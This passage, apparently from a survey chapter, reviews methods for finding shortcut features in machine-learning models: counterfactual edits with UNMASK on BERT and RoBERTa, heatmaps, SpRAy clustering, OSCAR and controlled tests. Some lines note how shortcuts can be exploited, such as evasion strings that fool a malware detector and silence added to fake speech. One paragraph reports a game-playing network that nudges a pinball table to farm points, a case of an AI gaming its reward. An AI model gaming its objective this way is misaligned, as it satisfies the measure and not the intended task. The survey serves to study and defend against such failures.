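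One remedy is to shuffle only among values that are plausible given the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment this way in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. With squared error and a linear model, ordinary shuffling gives an importance of $\nu_j = 2w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance. For a weight of 1 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is $2 \times 1/12$, or 0.167, whatever the correlation. Restricted shuffling replaces the variance with the part that the other features can't predict. At a correlation of 0.9, that part is roughly $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ of the variance, so the importance should be about 0.032. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated 0.0332.

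Ordinary and restricted shuffling can give very different scores. In a linear model of Boston house prices that also included products of pairs of features, a zoning variable scored about 220 with ordinary shuffling, more than any other feature and over twice the variance of the prices, which is about 84. With restricted shuffling, its score fell to 0.72 and two other features scored highest.

Restricted shuffling measures what a feature contributes beyond the others, which is more useful for understanding decisions about ordinary inputs. But ordinary shuffling is closer to the right test if an attacker can submit combinations of values that never occur naturally, because it also ignores the correlations between features.

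Correlated features can also hide reliance. Dekel and Shamir's SVM made no errors without one of its two copies of the label, so testing one feature at a time would have made both copies look unimportant. Removing a feature and retraining has the same weakness, and the retrained model may rely on different features from the original.

A researcher first has to choose which features to test. For classifiers of encrypted internet traffic, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank every field in a data packet by how much information it gives about the label, corrected for chance. They then inspect the top fields for ones with no meaningful connection to the task, such as checksums and timestamps, and mask or transform these to see whether a classifier's accuracy changes. They argue that a strong association with the label is necessary for a shortcut but not sufficient.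 It may not be necessary, though, because two fields can determine the label together when neither predicts it alone. A ranking of single fields would miss both.

### Counterfactual edits and the UNMASK pipeline

The most direct test of use is a *counterfactual edit*, which removes or adds one feature and keeps the correct label. If the output changes, the model depends on something that the edit changed. (Universal triggers are a related test, but some of those words can also change the correct answer.)

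*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the process from the first suspicion to the final edit. It was applied to BERT, a language model from 2018, and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggested superficial patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Of the 625 candidates, 172 remained after the program discarded duplicates and faulty code.

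The program then ran these 172 tests on the labelled examples and calculated an *odds ratio* for each pattern and label. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. To pass, a pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant association, first in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. The second check removes many patterns that stood out only by chance. Of the patterns that passed, the program kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

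Ravuru and Srivastava say in their introduction that "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but in their tables this number is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". About 53% of hypotheses with a word from the list were contradictions, compared with about 28% of hypotheses without one.

To find out whether the models use these patterns, GPT-4o edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For a label $y_k$ associated with the pattern, the effect of an edit is

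$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid \text{edited}) - p(y_k \mid \text{original})$$

Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. They trained each model three times, and the verdicts were the same every time.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
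| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all different words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
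| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | Yes | No |
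| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so correlations in the data can't explain the difference. The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one confirmed for neither model. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

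That example is weak because it rests on only 27 edited pairs. The probability of contradiction still fell by about 7 points on average, and by the paper's own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large. Every pair with this pattern also has a negation in the hypothesis, and BERT does rely on negation. The pattern may well affect BERT's predictions, but 27 pairs were too few to prove it.

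### Why no sentiment words were confirmed

The sentiment results are better evidence that a model may not use a correlated pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same process with BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. They found ten patterns in each, mostly lists of words such as "awful" or "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB were common enough to test. The edits did not confirm that BERT used any of them, and the average change in probability was less than one percentage point.

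Words like "awful" correlate with the label because they express what the label measures. An edit has to keep the review negative, so it can remove "awful" only if the rest of the review still expresses the same opinion. BERT's answer then correctly stays the same. In MultiNLI, a negation does not by itself make a sentence a contradiction, so an edit can remove it without changing the correct answer. If the model's answer changes anyway, the model was relying on the negation.

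The edits show that BERT doesn't depend on any particular word when the review expresses the same opinion in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the model has learned to ignore the sentiment words goes too far, because BERT may still use all such words and treat them as interchangeable. The sentiment test also used only one model, trained once.

Edits can confirm that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the pattern is spurious. On a dataset of toxic online comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Several were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

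The patterns can also replace some missing group labels. On the toxic comments, they captured six of the eight identity groups that human annotators marked, all except male and female. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced with these patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

### What an edit changes besides the feature

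An edit can unintentionally change the correct label. A graduate student checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that six had done so, including five of the 50 from MultiNLI. In one, "never" had become "rarely". If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the model's probability of contradiction should fall, so the fall isn't evidence of a shortcut. If one edit in ten did this and each lowered the probability by 70 points, these edits alone would lower the average by 7 points, about as much as the drop for the weakest confirmed patterns.

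This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The student counted borderline cases as failures, and all 50 pass under a more lenient reading. RoBERTa received the same edits, and its probabilities barely changed for three patterns. If those edits had often changed the correct answer, RoBERTa's probabilities should have changed too.

An edit can also change too little. In one example, the premise describes temples in Nepal built as pagodas, and the hypothesis denies that any are. GPT-4o removed "neither", "nor" and "no one" but added "cannot", which is not on the list of 21 negations, so the code counted the negation as removed. If a model relies on negation in general, such edits underestimate that reliance. Most examples also contain several patterns, which GPT-4o removed together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

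### Separating shortcuts from ordinary changes in the data

A detector can fail on new data because it relied on a spurious feature or because the new data are harder. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tried to separate these two causes in detectors of synthetic speech. In a widely used collection from 2019, real and fake recordings have different amounts of silence. Silence contains almost no information about how a voice was made, so adding some should not change the output of a detector that relies on the voice.

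Researchers added four seconds of silence to the start of recordings and measured the detection cost, a weighted sum of missed fakes and false alarms. Two of the detectors had ordinary training, and the other two were trained with random trimming of silence and other distortions. One detector of each kind was also trained on a second, newer collection. The costs in the table are calculated from the published relative changes.

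| Detector | Unaltered | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary, with more data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Silence trimmed | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Silence trimmed, with more data | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Silence increased the first detector's cost more than 60-fold, which is strong evidence of a shortcut that anyone with a fake recording could exploit. More training data helped, but the cost still rose about 16-fold, probably because the new recordings had the same differences in silence.

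The relative figures exaggerate the contrast with the other two detectors because those detectors' costs were already high. Rubio and colleagues describe these two as fully independent of silence. That is roughly true of the third detector, but the fourth one's cost doubled when all recordings had extra silence, an increase as large as the first detector's. Training on trimmed recordings also made both detectors far worse on unaltered recordings.

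Telephone compression, by contrast, raised the cost by 81% for the first detector and 68% for the third. Rubio and colleagues interpret such similar increases as a sign of an ordinary change in the data, because disrupting a shortcut should hurt only the models that use it. This comparison is useful, but it would miss a shortcut that all the tested models share. Rubio and colleagues also removed all sound below 2 kHz. Doing this to all recordings made every detector much worse, but that doesn't prove the detectors used a shortcut, because those frequencies contain genuine evidence about the voice.

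### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. Photographers tend to use different settings for different subjects, such as longer lenses for football than for plots of land, so these traces can predict what a picture shows.

Stojnić and colleagues examined vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could identify compression settings and camera details from these numbers far more often than chance. This proves that the numbers contain the information, but not that it affects recognition. To test that, they gave each test picture the label of the picture whose numbers were most similar to its own. In one setup, labelled pictures of the test picture's class shared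 its compression settings, and in the other, those of different classes did. If compression didn't matter, accuracy would be the same in both.

They then controlled the correlation by assigning one of 22 compression settings to each class in ImageNet and varying the share of training pictures that had their class's setting. The stronger the correlation, the more the settings interfered with recognition. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed like the training set, as one would expect if the networks used the settings as a shortcut. Networks trained with these correlations also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, though the researchers hadn't linked either to the classes.

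The strongest correlations were artificial. In ImageNet, the association between compression and class is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in a larger version it is 0.067. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. A test with natural camera settings supports the same explanation. Stojnić and colleagues selected three equally large sets of captioned web pictures with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and the encoder trained on the set with the strongest association had the most interference.

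Somebody has to suspect a feature before any of these tests can check it. Stojnić and colleagues knew to vary compression settings because earlier work had found that such settings affect predictions. Someone looking through misclassified photographs would have had no reason to try them. A program can suggest features automatically, but only those it can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK's true-or-false tests can't express a writer's style or the topic of a text.

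## Finding spurious features with explanations of the model's decisions

An explanation of a model's decision can point to a feature that nobody had thought to test. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually a *heatmap*, which colours each pixel according to its attribution. People have to recognise what the highlighted pixels depict and decide whether it is relevant to the task. They can then check whether the model relies on that feature by making an edit like those in the previous section.

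### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient times input and integrated gradients calculate attributions from slopes. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, instead divides the model's output among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues down to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule for one layer as

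$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share, or relevance, of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the lower layer contributed to it, usually its activation times the connecting weight. Unit $j$ splits its relevance in proportion to these contributions, and unit $i$ adds up what it receives from all the units above it.

The invented four-feature malware detector needs only one such step. The malicious app scored 2.5, and its three features contributed 2, 1 and 0.5. Dividing 2.5 in these proportions gives relevances of 1.43, 0.71 and 0.36, which add up to the output, as the relevances do at every layer of a network. The game strings get a relevance of zero, as they do with gradient times input.

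The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 4, 3 and −6.9, the total would be 0.1 and the rule would assign the inputs relevances of 240, 180 and −414. One variant adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. Another counts only the positive contributions, which gives relevances of 3.43 and 2.57 here. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for different layers and models, so a heatmap depends partly on which variants were used.

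They also used LRP on a network that had learned to play a video pinball game better than people do. The heatmaps never highlighted the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the network nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

### The photographer's watermark

The best-known shortcut found with LRP comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising small patches of a picture, and classified the summaries with a linear SVM. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They were about equally good at finding horses, scoring 80.5% and 81.6% respectively on the collection's standard measure.

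The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed in almost ten years.

The researchers then tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the network's prediction stayed the same. Adding the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label it as a horse. Anyone able to paste a small tag into a picture could therefore have manipulated this classifier. The finding became a standard example, and *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adapted the experiment to an anomaly detector trained to tell PASCAL's horses from ImageNet pictures. The detector's heatmaps also highlighted the watermarks,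 along with bars, grids and fences.

PASCAL VOC also records a box around each object, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could divide the average positive relevance outside the box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier relied much more on the surroundings than the network did, especially on water for boats and sky for aeroplanes. The network's highest ratios were for furniture such as chairs and sofas, which often appear together.

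### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, and a shortcut may affect only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and calculates how similar each pair is. Delzer and Bender describe a common choice for the similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

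$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The similarities define a network of links between heatmaps. If the links formed $k$ completely separate clusters, the graph Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the similarities, would have exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues. In practice, the number of small eigenvalues before a large gap suggests how many clusters there are. A person then looks at each cluster and works out what its heatmaps have in common.

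SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One showed horses with riders, two showed the watermark (one in upright pictures, the other in wide ones), and one showed hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy can't determine that hurdles are a poor reason to label an image as a horse, so a person has to decide that as well.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

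### Small groups and complex features

SpRAy needs enough examples to form clusters. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets in which the spurious feature almost always predicted the correct label. Most had 1,000 pictures, including one or two groups of ten in which the feature pointed to the wrong label. They used SpRAy to label each picture with its spurious feature, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. The table gives the share of correct labels in the best and worst of the four groups that SpRAy produced for each dataset.

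| Task | Spurious feature | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square bright or dark? | Brightness of the background | 100% | 81.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Boldness of an added watermark | 99.4% | 20.0% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's pictures | 99.8% | 64.5% |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

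The tissue row comes from a version with only one tiny group, because SpRAy didn't produce complete labels for the version with two. The 20% means that SpRAy labeled 30 pictures of unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only six did. The original demonstration of SpRAy also involved a watermark, but here every picture had one and only its boldness varied.

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and already knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same labels. The clearest heatmaps didn't always produce the best clusters.

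SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by other features, such as a black bar across tissue pictures or the background colour of portraits. These groupings were failures for Delzer and Bender's purpose, but they could help someone looking for an unknown shortcut. The black bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it. Confirming this would require another test, such as adding the bar to pictures of cancer.

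### Shortcuts missing from the picture

A heatmap can't highlight a feature that is absent, and a missing shortcut can be the reason for a mistake. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) therefore looked for the cause in the training pictures. They ranked each training example $z_i$ by how closely it is related to a test example $z_t$ in the model's learning:

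$$S(z_i, z_t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_t)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_i) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_t) \rVert}$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. If the gradients for two examples point in nearly the same direction, the score is close to 1, and a small training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. If the score is negative, a small step that reduces the loss on one increases it on the other.

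A better-known way to rank training examples is with *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on the test example would change if a training example counted slightly more. Computing them requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. They also tend to rank the same mislabelled or unusual pictures highly for many test pictures. Bacha and George found their results less satisfactory.

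To find which parts of an influential training picture matter, Bacha and George calculated how the influence score changes with each pixel, which gives a heatmap of the picture. To check the heatmaps on CIFAR-10, they kept only the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in a training picture and trained the network on it for one more step. The loss on the related test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels.

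They then put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep and fine-tuned a network to distinguish sheep from cows. On test pictures, which had no square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep. The training pictures with the highest scores were of sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

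The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grad-CAM, because the researchers applied it only to the test picture. It might have highlighted the square in the training pictures too. But someone who starts from a model's mistake has to know which training pictures to look at, and the ranking identifies them. The person then has to notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common, which is easy with a red square and may be much harder with a subtle feature.

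### From sound clips to words

In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes automated part of the inspection for audio classifiers in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. Their pipeline cut each recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silenced different combinations of them, and estimated each segment's importance from the changes in the classifier's output. It kept only the most important 10% of segments, and six audio-language models described the remaining audio. For each of these models, a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a list of five recurring sounds. The pipeline reported a sound if it appeared in at least three of the six lists.

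To create shortcuts, the researchers trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on target clips and the accuracy on all other clips, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the accompanying sound | Accuracy without it | Sounds reported |
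|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Accuracy fell significantly without the accompanying sound in the first four cases, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The pipeline identified three of the four sounds specifically and described the wind only as "continuous sound". It didn't report a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut, or any of the accompanying sounds for five control classifiers trained without them.

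Some of the other descriptions were wrong or puzzling. For the applause control, the list included "explosion", which misdescribed the applause itself, and "beep", which probably came from music that the silencing had cut off. A user who didn't know what was in the data would have to listen to the clips to rule these out. "Crowd noise", also on the list, may reflect a real shortcut, because 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related tags.

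The majority vote may also have discarded useful information. One audio-language model, Audio Flamingo Next, named every expected sound on its own, including the wind. But nobody could have known in advance which of the six models would do best, and the vote was meant to filter out sounds that a single model had reported by mistake.

### Directions for concepts

If someone already suspects a feature, they can measure how strongly the model's output responds to it without editing any inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced *concept activation vectors* for this purpose. The user collects pictures that contain a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures for comparison. They run both sets through the network, record the activations $a$ in one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector $v$ at right angles to the classifier's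 boundary is the direction of the concept in that layer. The sensitivity of the output $f$ to the concept is then

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, so moving the activations by 0.1 along the direction raises the output by about 0.1.

The sensitivity is only meaningful if the direction matches the concept. If most of the pictures with a watermark show horses and most of those without show something else, the direction will be a mixture of "watermark" and "horse". Delzer and Bender therefore calculated it from pictures of a single class. The direction usually worked better when they calculated it as the covariance between the activations and the concept's label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

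Concept activation vectors can't discover an unnamed shortcut alone, because someone has to choose the pictures. A cluster from SpRAy could provide them.

### Comparing how models rank regions

Some spurious features are hard to recognise in a heatmap. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't say which features they would use to do so. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the model under test with two others, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex.

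OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over all test pictures. It then measures whether the tested model and the sex predictor rank regions similarly beyond what the balanced model explains. This is a partial correlation. If $r_{TS}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are the ordinary correlations between the rankings of the tested model (T), the sex predictor (S) and the balanced model (B), it equals

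$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\, r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

For instance, if $r_{TS} = 0.7$ and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is $0.45/0.75 = 0.6$. OSCAR tests whether such a value could arise by chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the partial correlation each time.

Achara and colleagues trained models on data in which sex almost determined the label. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour in celebrity photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, the groups that did not fit the pattern had 25 training pictures each. As the researchers raised this number to 2,000, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell. It dropped below zero for the photographs and towards zero for the X-rays.

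By contrast, a simple classifier could read sex from the activations almost equally well whether or not the training data were balanced. For one network trained on the celebrity photographs, the classifier scored 0.982 when the training data had the fewest exceptions and 0.972 when they were balanced, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both versions of the network contained the information, but the one trained with the fewest exceptions relied on it far more.

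The statistical test probably overstates certainty because it shuffles the regions of a heatmap one by one, although neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. Two models can also use different features in the same place, such as the colour and the length of hair. OSCAR therefore gives evidence only about where a shortcut might be, and only for an attribute that someone has already suspected and labelled.

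Its median ranks can also hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues addressed this by making the comparison separately for each picture. They calculated how much each region added to the partial correlation, then grouped pictures with similar maps of these contributions. One version puts each picture in a single group, while the other lets a picture combine several patterns.

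Tests on five datasets revealed several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates, so an auditor could start with the groups where the model fails most. Weakening activations in the shortcut regions while strengthening those in task-relevant regions generally narrowed accuracy gaps between subgroups. The maps still need interpretation, because a region also counts as evidence of a shortcut if both the tested model and the attribute predictor rank it lower than expected. The method also requires labels for a known attribute.

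### Corrections based on explanations

Delzer and Bender had better results with explanations when they used them to correct models. They compared three correction methods that use explanations with two that don't, on nine versions of their five datasets.

Two of the explanation-based methods use a concept activation vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the spurious feature. The projection method (P-ClArC) replaces the part of the activations that lies along this direction with its average in pictures without the feature. The penalty method (RR-ClArC) trains the model further and adds its squared sensitivity to this direction to the loss.

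The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses a generator to make small, realistic changes to a picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if a model that detects smiles changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when only the watermark on a portrait becomes bolder, the correct answer is still "not smiling", so the method adds the altered picture to the training set with that label. The altered pictures can also reveal a shortcut that nobody had identified, because a person can see what the generator changed.

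The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups for six of the nine versions. All the methods that needed labels for the spurious feature used the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactuals | Training on the worst group | Last layer retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
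| Blond | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Tissue, two tiny groups | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue, one tiny group | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

An explanation-based method did best on eight of the nine versions, and the counterfactual method did best on six. However, Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, which also had an advantage because its teacher provided knowledge that the other methods didn't have. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because it normally uses fresh data. Here it reused training pictures, only 32 in most cases, and the network already classified almost all of them correctly.

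The counterfactual method doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, but the two methods based on concept vectors do. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, the penalty method's accuracy on the smiling pictures fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model. Projection still improved every model they tried it on. Part of the variation was probably chance, because in most datasets they had only two validation pictures from each tiny group to help choose settings.

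## Controlled tests of whether explanations reveal spurious features

In most of the successes in the previous section, an explanation drew attention to a watermark or a padded border, and an edit then confirmed that the model used it. These cases show that explanations can reveal shortcuts. But we can't learn from them how often explanations highlight something the model ignores, or how often they miss a shortcut, since shortcuts that everyone overlooked are never reported.

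To test whether explanations reveal spurious features, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. They plant a spurious signal in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether an explanation shows it. A good test also includes a model that ignores the signal. If the explanations for both models highlight the signal, the highlighting isn't evidence of a shortcut.

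### Confirming that the model uses the signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, applied this design to three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they planted a signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as invisible.

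To check that a model had learned the signal, they took pictures without it that the model did not assign to the signal's class $j$, and added it. The *spurious score* is the share of these pictures that the model then assigns to $j$:

$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{with signal}}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a model places 200 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class and adding the tag moves 180 of them into it, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

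The spurious score is calculated by repeating a counterfactual edit over many inputs, and it also measures how easily someone could exploit the shortcut. The reported 85% success rate of the game strings against CylancePROTECT is in effect a spurious score of 0.85. The vendor's tests found a 50% success rate, which would put the product between the two thresholds, a range that Adebayo and colleagues did not test. Their results therefore apply to models that depend on a signal almost completely or hardly at all.

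### Visible, unsuspected and invisible signals

The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network). They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, counting scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

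The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The first three columns of numbers compare a heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. The last column compares the spurious model's heatmaps with the normal model's for ordinary X-rays without a tag.

| Heatmap | Tag, model uses it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model uses it | Ordinary X-rays, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
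| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Heatmaps help somewhat if the signal is visible and the user already suspects it. When an X-ray had a tag and the model used it, the heatmaps resembled the ideal map at least moderately. But the heatmaps of the model that ignored the tag resembled it nearly as much. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient's similarity score was higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). Part of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, which would raise all the scores.

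Concept activation vectors were more reliable in these tests. They detected the tag and the stripes in the models that relied on those features, and were less prone to false alarms.

If the signal is visible but nobody suspects it, the user may look only at pictures that don't contain it. On such pictures, guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the spurious model and the normal one, so the user would have noticed nothing wrong. The other three methods' maps differed more between the models, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't there, and someone auditing a model rarely has a normal version to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors using only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and could not distinguish the spurious model's results from the normal one's. A program that proposes concepts by cutting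 pictures into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

This condition is stricter than those in many real audits. The photographer's watermark in PASCAL VOC was so common that anyone who looked through a few dozen heatmaps of horses would probably have seen it. The test is closer to auditing a finished model with only a set of clean pictures from another hospital.

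Suspecting a spurious signal barely helps users detect a model's reliance on it if the signal is invisible. No heatmap scored above 0.21 for blurred hand X-rays, and concept activation vectors also struggled to detect the blur. Ranking the training pictures by their influence on a decision worked better. When a test picture contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it too if the model relied on it, even for blur. The user still had to choose a blurred picture to start from and notice what the top-ranked pictures had in common.

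The rankings could also be falsely reassuring. Researchers often judge them by the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. That share was higher for the spurious models, so their rankings looked better by this standard than those of the normal models.

### Whether explanations help people reject a faulty model

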